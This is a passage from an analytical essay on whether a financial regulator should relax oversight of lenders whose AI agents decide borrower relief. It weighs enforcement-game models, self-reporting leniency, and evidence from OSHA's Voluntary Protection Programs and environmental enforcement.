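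A more basic difficulty is that many firms rarely deal with their regulator. Scholz quotes figures of 1,515 sites for each federal workplace safety inspector in the United States, compared with 63 for each inspector at California's milk and dairy division. With so few sites, the dairy inspector can visit often enough to play tit for tat, which the safety inspector mostly can't do. The FCA is probably closer to the safety inspector for all but the largest lenders. For such cases, Scholz considers a harsher strategy, in which the agency permanently refuses to cooperate with any firm whose record of violations passes a certain limit. This makes rare encounters matter more, but a blacklisted firm has no reason to reform. A better response is to make contact more frequent. An agent can log every decision it makes, so a lender could report refusal rates and the results of its sampling each month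 at much less cost than a monthly inspection, though someone would still have to check that the reports were true.

Other critics say that some harms are too grave for regulators to begin with persuasion. If the agent is wrongly refusing hundreds of borrowers a week, the FCA can't spend two months on friendly advice. Defenders partly answer this objection by saying that starting at the bottom of the pyramid is only a presumption. Van der Heijden's review in Regulatory Frontlines reports that an early penalty can show that the regulator is serious, and that where the rule of law is weak regulators may need to "go hard, go early".

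A presumption with exceptions still needs a rule for when to make an exception, and the regulator can base that rule on hazard. It can also restrict an AI agent on the first day to prevent harm, while still treating the agent's managers as people who want to put things right.

Escalation can also cause resentment. Van der Heijden's review describes firms that see it as bullying, especially those that know little about the rules. It also describes a "vicious circle of antagonism" in which harsh enforcement makes sceptical firms more sceptical. Parker gives the theory's reply, which is that people accept coercion more readily when the regulator has tried dialogue first. Nielsen and Parker, however, found no effect of tit for tat on attitudes. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) suggests that the strategy is more likely to succeed where the law matches the moral views of the people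 it governs. Lenders probably agree that refusing relief to a sick borrower by mistake is wrong, but they may feel differently about a fine for a missing document.

In *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, Mascini (2013) argues that the pyramid appealed to officials because it endorsed their professional discretion, and to scholars because it offered a practical improvement that fitted a wider habit of taking the politics out of regulating capitalism. He says readers then reduced Ayres and Braithwaite's book to its diagram and neglected its central questions about business and democracy. Parker's account supports the reply that the fault lies in how people used the book, since Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public interest groups to take part in the negotiations, an arrangement they called tripartism. But proposals for latitude are open to the same criticism if they adopt the gentle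 base of the pyramid and leave out the sanctions and the people affected, such as borrowers.

### Starting at the bottom or earning a place

In Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, every firm starts at the gentlest level of enforcement, and the regulator must find a reason to move it up. The proposal instead starts a firm under ordinary oversight, which the regulator relaxes only if the firm gives it a reason to.

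Starting strict helps the FCA's credibility. To climb the pyramid, it must establish that the lender has failed to respond, but to refuse or end latitude, it may only have to say that the lender's evidence is not good enough. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* describes energy regulators in the Chinese province of Jiangsu who enforced new rules formally and coercively at first, then became more flexible once they knew how each firm behaved. Van der Heijden counts the resulting energy savings among the substantial successes in his review.

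But the regulator also needs different evidence. In the pyramid it watches how the lender responds to an actual fault, whereas an application for latitude may contain mostly policies and certificates, which are easier to prepare for the occasion. Braithwaite (2002), in *Rewards and Regulation*, argues that rewards are less useful than punishment in regulation for a related reason. A firm in a competitive market can't arrange its own reward, but a firm facing a single regulator is tempted to game the criteria. He has since added a "pyramid of supports" that builds on firms' strengths, so he doesn't reject encouragement altogether.

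*Profitable Misconduct* (2026), a study of managers' pay and law enforcement, shows that reducing penalties for firms that report themselves or adopt compliance programmes can also increase social harm by making misconduct more profitable. Scholz's model favours lower penalties for cooperative firms, but the firms in that model have complied, whereas a discount for having a programme also goes to firms whose programme failed.

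Earning a place takes time, and Scholz's payoffs suggest roughly how long a firm will wait. Suppose a firm must comply under strict oversight for n rounds before the agency becomes flexible. It pays $4 million in each of those rounds and $2 million in each later round, whereas evading throughout would cost it $3 million a round. Complying is worthwhile only if wⁿ is greater than one half. If w is 0.8, the firm will accept three rounds of probation but not four. Real firms might accept more, since ordinary oversight is presumably milder than the strict enforcement in Scholz's table. But a regulator that asks for many years of evidence may find that the only applicants are lenders that would have governed their agents well anyway.

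## Does the prospect of latitude make firms behave better?

The second premise is that some lenders that would have left their agents unwatched will monitor them properly to win or keep latitude. Scholz's game suggests that lenient treatment can sustain good conduct, but in his game the agency learns after every round what the firm did. A regulator overseeing many firms mostly learns this only when it inspects them.

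Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, modelled that situation to explain why many American firms obeyed pollution rules although inspectors seldom came and fines were low. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes his model. In the model, the regulator keeps a trusted group, which it inspects rarely and fines lightly, and a strict group, which it inspects often and fines more. When inspectors find a violation at a trusted firm, the regulator moves that firm to the strict group. When they find a strict-group firm complying, the firm gets a chance to return to the trusted group.

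In the model, the regulator can't get every firm to comply just by raising fines. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) gives reasons this assumption is realistic: statutes often cap fines, a firm can't pay more than it owns, and severe penalties that a regulator rarely uses can look arbitrary.

### A worked example

Suppose it costs a lender 100 a period to monitor its agent properly. The units could be thousands of pounds and the period a quarter. The lender complies if it pays for the monitoring and violates if it doesn't. It values a pound in any period at 0.9 of a pound in the period before.

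| | Trusted group | Strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection each period | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fine for a violation | 0 | 150 |
| What an inspection can change | A violator moves to the strict group | A complier returns to the trusted group |

In the strict group the expected fine is 0.5 × 150 = 75, which is less than the cost of complying. A lender that looked only one period ahead would therefore violate. But complying also gives it an even chance of getting back into the trusted group. Let V₁ and V₂ be the total discounted cost of starting in the trusted and the strict group, for a lender that violates in the former and complies in the latter:

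- V₁ = 0.9 × (0.9V₁ + 0.1V₂)
- V₂ = 100 + 0.9 × (0.5V₁ + 0.5V₂)

The solution is V₁ ≈ 141 and V₂ ≈ 297. Violating for one period in the strict group would cost the lender an expected 75 + 0.9 × 297 ≈ 342, so complying there is cheaper. Complying for one period in the trusted group would cost it 100 + 0.9 × 141 ≈ 227, so violating there is cheaper.

In each period, inspectors catch a tenth of the trusted lenders and readmit half of the strict ones. These flows balance when the trusted group is five times as large as the strict group, so the strict group, which complies, makes up one sixth of all lenders. The average chance of inspection is (5/6 × 0.1) + (1/6 × 0.5), or one in six. If the regulator spread the same inspections evenly over all lenders and kept the fine at 150, the expected fine would be 25 and nobody would comply. Under uniform inspection, lenders would comply only if the chance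 of inspection reached two in three.

Sorting firms by their record therefore gets some compliance where uniform treatment gets none. The result complicates the case for latitude, though, because the only lenders that comply are those that have lost it. They want to be trusted again because they could then stop paying for monitoring.

### Making trusted status worth keeping

Latitude can change this if it gives trusted lenders something they would hate to lose. Suppose a trusted lender is allowed to let its agent decide alone, while a lender in the strict group must pay staff to approve each decision, at an extra cost of L per period.

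Take a lender that complies in both groups. It pays the compliance cost c wherever it is, so the only disadvantage of being outside the trusted group is L now, plus the same disadvantage next period if inspectors haven't yet readmitted it. With p₂ as the chance of inspection in the strict group and β as the discount factor, the total disadvantage D is

D = L + β(1 − p₂)D, which gives D = L / (1 − β(1 − p₂)).

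By violating while trusted, the lender saves c today but runs a risk p₁ of an inspection that costs it D from the next period on. It keeps complying if

c ≤ p₁·β·L / (1 − β(1 − p₂)).

With c at 100, the reward has to be at least this large:

| Chance of inspection in the trusted group (p₁) | Smallest L that keeps a trusted lender compliant |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 204 |
| 0.1 | about 611 |
| 0.05 | about 1,222 |
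| 0 | no amount is enough |

Latitude works as a reward only if the regulator still checks the firms it trusts. Fewer inspections make a poor reward, as in Scholz's game, but here the reason is that each inspection the regulator gives up means the rest of the package must be worth more. Letting the agent act alone doesn't have this problem, provided the checks continue. An inspector could, for example, review a sample of the agent's decisions, with the sample size depending on how rare the harm is. The quality of inspections matters as well as their frequency. If inspectors miss half the violations, a 0.1 chance of inspection gives only a 0.05 chance of detecting a violation.

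A large enough reward gives the regulator more compliance with fewer inspections. When L is above 611 and p₁ is 0.1, every lender eventually complies and becomes trusted, and the average chance of inspection falls from one in six to one in ten.

But 611 is about six times the cost of the monitoring. Skipping an inspection is unlikely to be worth that much to a lender. Operating without the staff who approve every refusal might be worth that much, but those staff also protect borrowers from bad decisions. The latitude most likely to motivate the lender would therefore also do the most harm if the regulator trusted the wrong firm.

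### Evidence from the laboratory and from air pollution

Cason and Gangadharan tested the original model, without the extra loss L, on 114 students at Purdue University. Each student made 61 choices between complying and violating, with a 20% chance of inspection in the trusted group and a 50% chance in the strict one. In the most telling case, complying cost 200 and the expected fine in the strict group was 150. The model predicts that everyone in the strict group will comply if a clean inspection brings a 90% chance of returning to the trusted group, and that nobody will if the chance is 10%. In the experiment, students complied 63% of the time when the chance was 90% and 51% of the time when it was 10%. The prospect of regaining trust improved conduct, but much less than the model predicts. In the cases where the model predicts that students in the trusted group will violate, they did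 so in 73% to 93% of their choices.

Cason and Gangadharan explain the gap by supposing that people make mistakes, but fewer when mistakes cost more. If managers are similar, a regulator should set the reward well above the threshold, because at the threshold itself the lender gains nothing by complying.

The experiment also bears on how long a lender should wait for readmission. In the worked example, cutting the chance of return from 0.5 to 0.25 a period would lower the necessary L from 611 to about 361, because the penalty for losing trust would last longer. But students in the strict group complied less when return was unlikely, so a regulator that makes readmission too slow may weaken compliance among firms that have already lost trust.

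The best evidence on actual firms comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which labels serious or repeat air polluters "high priority violators" and inspects and fines them more. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates how plants decide when to invest in cleaner equipment, then simulates what would happen if fines no longer escalated. Pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same. To keep damage constant, the EPA would have to raise fines by 519%. This strongly supports making treatment depend on a firm's record, although it is a simulation and tests harsher treatment for bad firms, not rewards for good ones.

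In an earlier version of the study, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018) estimated that being a high priority violator cost the average plant as much as a fine of $10,900 a quarter. They estimated the equivalent cost of an inspection at about $8,200, though this was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and that of an investment in cleaner equipment at $480,000. The equipment can last for years, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that relief from inspections alone would rarely cover the cost of a large improvement.

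A simulation can't show how real plants respond to the change. *The Clean Air Act Watch List* (2016) comes closer, using an internal EPA tracking list of facilities that the agency began to publish in late 2011. The average probability of a violation fell by 10 to 15 percentage points after a facility was first listed. Again, firms responded to the prospect of worse treatment.

Several extensions limit how far Harrington's result carries over to latitude:

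- Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that it may fail when firms differ and the regulator doesn't know their compliance costs. In the worked example, an L of 300 with p₁ at 0.1 would keep a lender honest only if monitoring cost it 49 or less, so the reward would mostly reach lenders that find good governance cheap.
- Cason and Gangadharan describe a variant by Lana Friesen in which the regulator never inspects trusted firms but moves some of them into the strict group at random. It needs slightly fewer inspections for the same overall compliance. A trusted firm then has no reason to comply, however, which is hardly acceptable if its agent is acting alone.
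- Innes and Sam (2008) suggest that an implicit promise of fewer inspections may be a sensible way to draw firms into voluntary pollution programmes, because participants adopt management practices that make later reductions cheaper. If a lender's first monitoring system cut its running cost from 100 to 30, the L needed to keep it compliant would fall from 611 to about 183.

Incentives also do little for a lender that doesn't understand what good monitoring requires. Advice and training may help such firms more than the prospect of more latitude. *Do 'Carrots' Work?* (Stafford, 2011) found that federal advice and training increased compliance with American hazardous waste rules.

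### Leniency for firms that report themselves

A regulator can also reward a firm for admitting a fault. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how to do this without weakening deterrence. Suppose the FCA has a one-in-five chance of discovering that a lender's agent wrongly refused a group of borrowers, and the fine is £1 million. The expected fine is £200,000. If the FCA charges £200,000, or slightly less, to a lender that reports the fault, the lender has reason to report. It still expects to pay about as much for causing the fault as before, but inspectors no longer have to look for it.

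The benefit in this model is cheaper enforcement, not better conduct. It depends on the threat to firms that stay silent, since without inspections the expected fine would be zero, and so would the charge for confessing. The model also assumes that the lender knows what its agent did, but finding out costs money. Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, point out that a firm therefore needs a somewhat larger discount to make checking worthwhile. If the FCA lowered the charge to £170,000 for that reason, each fault would cost a monitoring lender £30,000 less, and the lender would have slightly less reason to prevent one.

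The EPA has tried a version of this since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, a firm that finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it within 21 days and corrects it within 60 can escape the part of the fine that reflects the gravity of the offence, though the EPA can still recover whatever the firm gained from the violation. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that regulators moved enforcement away from firms that reported themselves, and that these firms later improved their compliance and environmental performance, which is encouraging for the second premise. However, their earlier working paper (Toffel and Short 2008) found strong evidence of both effects only at facilities with clean records, and none at those with worse histories, so leniency may have helped good firms improve without visibly reforming bad ones.

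Less encouragingly, the violations firms chose to report were mostly paperwork failures. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) found that failures of reporting or record-keeping made up 91.5% of the violations in cases under the Audit Policy, compared with 17% in cases the EPA found by ordinary enforcement. Of 600 violations described in one EPA newsletter, 511 appear to have been a telephone company's failures to tell local authorities about batteries containing acid. The policy excludes violations that may cause serious harm, which probably explains some of the difference. Still, a lender under a similar scheme might report missing documents but not the loans it wrongly refused.

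### When monitoring creates evidence

Good monitoring can create problems for an AI deployer by revealing faults. Reed and colleagues argue that a firm that monitors closely can no longer plead ignorance and can be obliged to intervene. They think firms will prefer ignorance when knowledge comes too late to prevent harm but early enough to establish responsibility. Suppose the lender's weekly sample shows on Friday that its agent wrongly refused 40 borrowers on Monday. The lender now has a dated record of the fault, may owe compensation and may have to suspend the agent, while a competitor that sampled nothing has none of these problems yet.

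This makes compliance more expensive in Harrington's model. If monitoring exposes the lender to an extra 50 a period in expected fines and compensation, complying costs it 150 instead of 100, and the L needed at an inspection chance of 0.1 rises from 611 to about 917.

Firms have had reason to worry that regulators will penalize them for problems they report themselves. Pfaff and colleagues describe how the brewer Coors audited its Colorado operations and discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. After Coors disclosed the emissions, which officials would never have known about otherwise, the state used the disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines.

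Ignorance is not always a good defence, though. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no person had decided to discriminate and that the fault lay in a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected the argument. Where the law demands a result, as it did there, a firm that doesn't check its system for faults gains mainly because others are less likely to discover them.

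One response is to give firms legal protection when they audit themselves. Many American states have done this for environmental audits, through "privilege", which keeps an audit report out of evidence, or "immunity", which spares a firm penalties for violations it reports. *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes, 2013) compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003. Privilege tended to reduce both toxic pollution and government inspections, apparently because more firms audited themselves. Sweeping immunity increased both, which Guerrero and Innes attribute to firms having less reason to prevent pollution. These results favour protecting audit reports over broadly waiving penalties.

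Even privilege could hurt the borrower. If the lender's review showed that the agent had overlooked her illness, she might be unable to use that review in court. A narrower protection would cover the lender's analysis but leave the agent's original logs, and the borrower's own file, available as evidence. American privilege laws already make a similar distinction, since they don't protect information that also appears in legally required reports. With this narrower protection, the borrower would keep the means to prove her case. The lender would still face some liability for what it recorded, so latitude would have to be worth more to it than under full privilege.

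## Meta-regulation and the record in workplace safety

Even if the prospect of latitude persuades the lender to monitor its agent, borrowers gain only if the monitoring reduces wrongful refusals, which is the third premise. AI agents are too new to have much of a record on this, but workplace safety has a long one. American regulators have treated well-managed worksites more leniently since 1982. Injuries are easier to count than wrongful refusals, though employers do much of the counting.

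### From self-regulation to management systems

Also in 1982, Braithwaite published an article on enforced self-regulation. This approach later became the second level of his and Ayres's pyramid for whole industries. Scott's *The Regulatory State and Beyond* credits the article with recognising how much regulation depends on businesses while still giving the state the central role in setting norms, monitoring and enforcing. Under enforced self-regulation, the lender might write a rule that an employee must read every refusal to a borrower who mentions illness, and the FCA could punish the lender for breaking it.

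Under meta-regulation, an idea Parker put forward in 2002, the regulator focuses on how a firm makes and revises its rules rather than on the rules themselves. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, describe this as the government managing the risk management of firms. Inspectors spend less time checking compliance with rules and more time examining the firm's own systems, in the hope that the firm will start to examine itself critically. The FCA would ask the lender how it found out that its agent overlooks illnesses, and why it took three months to do so.

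Management-based regulation, a term that Cary Coglianese and David Lazer developed in 2003, is a more definite idea, in which the law requires each firm to plan. According to Coglianese and Crum's *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), the firm usually has to identify and monitor its risks, write and follow procedures to address them, and document what it changes. It may also have to keep the plan up to date and let outsiders audit it.

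This approach suits industries such as food processing and chemicals, where plants differ too much for one set of precautions to fit them all. It is most useful where the regulator can't easily define or measure the result it wants. If the FCA knew which precaution prevents wrongful refusals, it could require that precaution, and if it could count wrongful refusals reliably, it could limit their number. Requiring firms to plan is an option when the FCA can do neither.

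Success also depends on conditions within the firm. Reviewing earlier research, Gunningham and Sinclair conclude that a management system works only if managers are committed to it and workers accept it as their own. Several of the studies they cite found that the quality of management mattered far more than the system. This is a problem for regulators, who can require a firm to adopt a system but can't make its managers and workers committed to it.

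None of these theories requires a reward. A regulator can offer latitude to firms that adopt good systems, or it can make the systems compulsory. Gunningham and Sinclair quote a finding by Coglianese and Jennifer Nash that compulsory schemes appear "to have the clearest and strongest effects". They class regulatory flexibility among the schemes that encourage good management without requiring it. So evidence from compulsory schemes can support the claim that management systems reduce harm, but it doesn't show that rewarding firms with latitude for adopting them does.

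### The Voluntary Protection Programs

The longest trial of the reward version is the Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP), run by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA exempts sites in the programme from routine inspections, but every safety rule still applies, and inspectors still come after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint. This is much less latitude than allowing an AI agent to refuse borrowers by itself.

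The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the scheme in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009). At that time, a site that wanted to join needed:

- a safety management system, in place for at least a year, with four elements: leadership by managers with the involvement of employees, analysis of the site's hazards, controls against those hazards, and training;
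- injury and illness rates below its industry's average, which it could take from any one of the three most recent years;
- no open enforcement action, and no wilful violation in the previous three years;
- a successful visit, usually lasting about four days, by three to five reviewers who checked the injury records, interviewed staff and walked through the site. (Some reviewers were volunteers from other VPP sites.)

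Sites in the highest category, Star, then had a new review every three to five years. The tests cover results as well as governance, so they are stricter than those of a scheme that grants latitude for governance alone.

The programme grew from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008, partly because OSHA's national office gave each region a target for new approvals. OSHA officials told GAO that the sites consistently reported injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. They considered these rates the best measure of success and had no plans to evaluate the programme further. The one evaluation OSHA had commissioned was a questionnaire that only 34% of the sites completed, and nobody checked their answers.

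GAO found that OSHA often failed to apply its own conditions. Between January 2003 and August 2008, 32 workers died at 30 of the sites, and OSHA's programme files did not record how its regional VPP staff had responded. Interviews and inspection files showed that five of these sites had withdrawn and five had gone on one-year conditional status. Staff had not yet reviewed three others because investigations were still open. OSHA had left the remaining 17, including one with three separate deaths, in the programme until their next scheduled review. Another site kept its Star status despite seven serious violations related to a death.

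These deaths show that a VPP site could fail badly and keep its latitude without anyone having to write down why, but not that VPP sites were unusually dangerous. GAO's national figures imply about 5 deaths a year for every 100,000 workers. At that rate, a workforce of 400,000, a cautious estimate for the federally run part of the programme, would have had about 20 deaths a year, whereas these sites had about six. The comparison is rough because much of the national total comes from dangerous trades with few VPP sites, such as farming.

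The injury rates were also less reassuring than OSHA suggested. In 2007, 12% of sites had at least one three-year average rate above their industry's. One site reported 10.0 cases per 100 workers when the industry average was 2.4. Another had been above average in each of the four previous years and was still a Star site. GAO also compared the rates that sites reported with those OSHA's reviewers found on site visits. The two differed at 35% of the sites with usable data, and one site that had reported a rate of zero had a rate of 1.7. In almost 80% of cases, the regional office had not obtained the approval it needed to see workers' medical records, so it couldn't properly verify the rates.

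### The programme since 2009

OSHA accepted most of the criticism. That August, Barab's memorandum *Improving OSHA's Administration of VPP* (2009) told regional administrators what to change. OSHA's current *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026) is stricter about deaths. Within 30 days of a report that an employee has died, the site becomes "Inactive Pending Inspection" and OSHA asks it to take down its VPP flag. If the death was work-related and OSHA issues citations, regional officials must meet the site's managers and then either begin to remove the site or confirm to the national office that no further action is needed. A removed site returns to the routine inspection lists and can't reapply for three years.

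The manual also gives workers some power over whether a site keeps its latitude. A site can lose its place if its union withdraws support, and loses it automatically if OSHA makes a final finding that the site retaliated against a whistleblower. The proposal for AI has no obvious equivalent, because the people at risk from the lender's agent are mostly borrowers, who have no union. A debt advice charity might play a role similar to the union's.

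In other respects, OSHA is relaxing the programme. In August 2025 it announced plans for a new level, VPP Elite, which it has since introduced. Sites with 15 or more consecutive years in VPP and a clean recent record can now go seven to eight years between reviews. In Scholz's example of repeated enforcement, a firm that gives next year a weight of 0.8 would give a review seven years away a weight of only 0.21, far too low to keep it complying. Elite sites must still report every year, and inspectors still respond to deaths and complaints, so the comparison exaggerates the danger. But the sites write the yearly reports themselves, and GAO had found such reports unreliable.

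Sites with 25 years in the programme can choose VPP Emeritus status instead. They stop sending reports and may buy a brass plate, but they leave VPP and go back on the routine inspection lists. OSHA's newer Safety Champions Program also separates recognition from latitude. The law firm Reed Smith, in *OSHA launches Safety Champions Program* (2026), warns employers not to expect participation to protect them from inspections or citations. If some firms want the recognition more than the exemption, a regulator can encourage good management without giving up any checks.

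VPP still rests on agency policy, which a new administration could change. A commentary in the National Law Review argues that employers would invest more if Congress wrote the programme into law. Scholz's model supports this argument, because a firm does more to keep a reward that it expects to last. A bill to write the programme into law, the *Michael Enzi Voluntary Protection Program Act of 2025*, came before a House committee in September 2025. A statute would also make the programme harder to end if a proper evaluation found that it didn't work.

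### Three explanations for a low injury rate

If VPP sites do report half as many injuries as their industries, the reason may be that safer sites join. The management systems may also prevent injuries, or the sites may record fewer of the injuries they have.

Selection can produce an impressive record even if the programme has no effect. The economist David Levine (2012) explained this to a congressional hearing on VPP with an example of 100 firms that all adopt the programme's methods, which in this example do nothing. Suppose each firm starts with 4 injuries a year per 100 workers. Two years later, chance has taken 30 of them down to 2 and another 30 up to 6. Only the 30 lucky firms qualify to join. Members then have half the industry's injuries, and each can point to a decline that began when it adopted the methods. (The numbers of injuries and of lucky firms are illustrative.)

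If nothing had changed, though, the lucky firms would soon drift back towards 4. A site that stays well below average for 15 years is either safer than its competitors or consistently under-reporting. But it may already have been safer before it joined, in which case the programme didn't cause the difference.

Under-reporting is a serious possibility because employers need a low injury rate to enter the program and stay in it. Some employees told GAO that managers used this requirement to pressure workers not to report injuries. Employers' records can also be badly wrong without such a program. Levine notes that after OSHA fined a few big factories millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the largest factories reported more than twice as many injuries per worker as before. Better reporting presumably explains much of the increase.

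The best evidence that management systems improve safety comes from a private standard, OHSAS 18001, which required certain processes and procedures but no particular injury rate. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined records of certified American workplaces from some of the world's largest certification bodies for 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, so the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed over time. Certification reduced the total number of injury and illness cases by an estimated 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

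This is encouraging for the third premise, because a certificate for having the right procedures was associated with fewer injuries. But matching can't remove every difference. A new plant manager might seek certification and also replace dangerous machines, and any drop in injuries from the new machines would look like an effect of certification. The injury data are also based on employers' own records, although a certificate that requires no particular injury rate gives managers less reason to hide injuries than VPP does.

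All three explanations can be true at once. The following table shows how they could add up to a rate 50% below average. The 20% effect of the management system comes from research, but the other figures are invented.

| | Injuries per 100 workers |
|---|---|
| Industry average | 4.0 |
| The site was already 20% safer before it joined | 3.2 |
| Its management system prevents 20% of the remaining injuries | 2.6 |
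| It records only 78% of the injuries that still happen | 2.0 |

How much this matters depends on what the regulator wants latitude to achieve. If the aim is to move inspectors to more dangerous sites, selection is good enough, because this site is safer than average, whatever the reason. If the aim is to improve conduct, the regulator can count only the step from 3.2 to 2.6. The last step serves neither purpose, and it could grow if the regulator rewarded a low rate more heavily.

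To separate the explanations, a regulator needs to follow every firm that tries the methods, including those that fail to qualify, and to use records that the reward doesn't distort. The lender might have richer customers, who seldom need relief, and the FCA could check for this selection effect by comparing lenders that have similar customers. The lender might also under-report by counting a refusal as wrongful only if the borrower complains. The FCA could check for that by having outsiders re-decide a random sample of cases.

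### What inspections achieve

VPP sites are exempt from routine inspections, so any harm from this latitude depends on what those inspections would have prevented. The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors often visit after an accident, and injuries tend to fall after a bad year even without an inspection. From 1996 to 2006, California's regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random, which makes it possible to separate the effect of inspections from that tendency.

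*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 others of similar size in the same industries and regions. It used workers' compensation claims instead of employers' injury logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can make an inspection look as if it caused injuries. Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards and 26% lower injury costs. The improvement seemed to last at least five years, and the study found no sign of harm to sales, jobs or firm survival.

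The U.S. Department of Labor rates this evidence as moderate rather than strong. The regulator chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the full list it drew from and had to find comparison firms themselves. Injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes the result more credible.

The same three researchers later studied a much larger sample of 13,251 workplaces in a federal programme. OSHA had used a lottery to choose which workplaces to inspect among those with two to four times the average injury rate. Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, reports in its summary, *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, that selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). For the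 workplaces that inspectors visited, the estimated reduction was 4%, or 0.8 fewer serious injuries per inspection. The effect may look smaller than in California partly because this study used OSHA's data, in which recorded injuries could rise after an inspection if workplaces kept fuller records.

Even the smaller effect would justify the expense. A federal inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so OSHA spent about $4,250 for each serious injury prevented, not counting what employers spent on repairs. GAO quotes a National Safety Council estimate that a workplace injury cost about $39,000 in 2007.

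These numbers also allow a rough estimate of what a regulator could gain by moving inspectors. If the 0.8 serious injuries prevented by an inspection are 4% of the total, the average site in the federal study would have had about 20 over the period. Sites in that study had about three times the average injury rate, so a VPP site of the same size with half the average rate would have had about 3.3. An inspection there would prevent only about 0.13, so moving it to the more dangerous site would prevent about 0.67 more injuries. Moderate under-reporting wouldn't change this much. If the VPP site recorded only 78% of its injuries, the gain would still be about 0.63.

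This is the best argument for latitude in the workplace record, and it requires only that the programme identify safer sites, not that it make them safer. However, it assumes that the programme frees inspectors for other work, and VPP probably doesn't free many. According to Levine, state and federal regulators carried out about 97,000 inspections in 2006, about half of them in response to complaints or accidents. The country had about 8.6 million worksites, so a typical site could expect a routine inspection less than once a century. Even a site ten times as likely to be inspected would wait about 18 years. To exempt a site from these routine inspections, OSHA sent three to five people there for about four days when the site applied, then reviewed the site again every few years.

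GAO reached a similar conclusion about the agency's resources, finding that VPP's growth left less for other worksites. OSHA has since said that the programme "has stretched OSHA resources" and made it harder to ensure the quality of applicants' safety systems, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA seeks comment on ways to modernize and improve VPP*. Trusting a firm saves a regulator time only if establishing that trust takes less time than the regulator would otherwise have spent on the firm. That might be true of the largest lenders, for which the FCA has drawn up detailed supervisory programmes, but it is unlikely to be true of a small lender that the FCA would hardly ever have visited.

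### Systems that exist mainly on paper

The estimate of 20% for certified workplaces is an average, and some management systems do much less. Gunningham and Sinclair studied two Australian mining companies, each with several sites. In one, the sites interpreted and carried out the same corporate safety standards differently, and trust between workers and managers helped explain why some sites were safer than others. The other company had largely let each mine run its own safety and struggled to introduce more central control. Management requirements imposed from outside also failed to change behaviour at mines where the workplace culture didn't support them.

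Some sites responded with what Gunningham and Sinclair call ritualism, where people follow procedures without trying to achieve their purpose. They might fill in a hazard form at the start of a shift because somebody counts the forms. Trust matters because a safety system depends on people reporting problems. A miner who reports a near miss, or an employee at the relief desk who admits she approved 40 refusals without reading them, has to believe that the manager will fix the problem, not punish them for raising it.

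Evidence from two companies can't show how common this is. The two researchers later studied 10 mine sites in three coal companies for *Building trust*. Their book *Managing Mining Hazards* similarly concludes that audits, reporting and monitoring are fully effective only when supported by trust and commitment.

One lesson is that a regulator should be careful about granting latitude to a whole company. Head office may sincerely believe in its safety system and document it excellently while one of its mines ignores it. VPP reduces this problem by mostly approving individual worksites. The FCA could likewise grant latitude for one agent at one relief desk instead of trusting the lender in everything it does with AI. Consistency across sites is partly easier to achieve with an agent, because the lender can install the same software and limits everywhere. But the employees who review the agent's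 decisions may still work very differently in different offices.

Gunningham and Sinclair also point out that an inspector can measure the height of a guardrail whether or not the firm is trustworthy. Parts of a safety management system are open to several legitimate interpretations, so an inspector who assesses one has to rely more on the firm's good faith. This is a problem when the purpose of the assessment is to find out which firms deserve trust.

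### Environmental and food safety programmes

Evidence from other fields is mixed, and voluntary schemes have the weaker record. Levine cites research that found no evidence of better environmental performance under two of them, the chemical industry's Responsible Care and the ski industry's Sustainable Slopes. Gunningham and Sinclair report that some larger studies of environmental management systems found improvements and others didn't. They suggest that some companies may have adopted such systems for appearances.

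Compulsory planning has had better results. Coglianese and Crum cite Lori Bennear, who found that toxic air pollution fell in American states that required plants to draw up prevention plans. They also cite Travis Minor and Matt Parrett, who found fewer foodborne illnesses after regulators introduced a planning requirement known as HACCP. HACCP requires a food company to identify where in its process contamination could occur, and to control and monitor those points.

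One plausible reason for the difference is that a compulsory scheme includes firms that would never have volunteered, and these may have the most room to improve. A voluntary scheme mostly attracts firms that already manage well or want to look as if they do. Offering latitude should attract more firms than offering recognition alone, but the additional firms may care more about the latitude than about managing well.

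### The case for leashes

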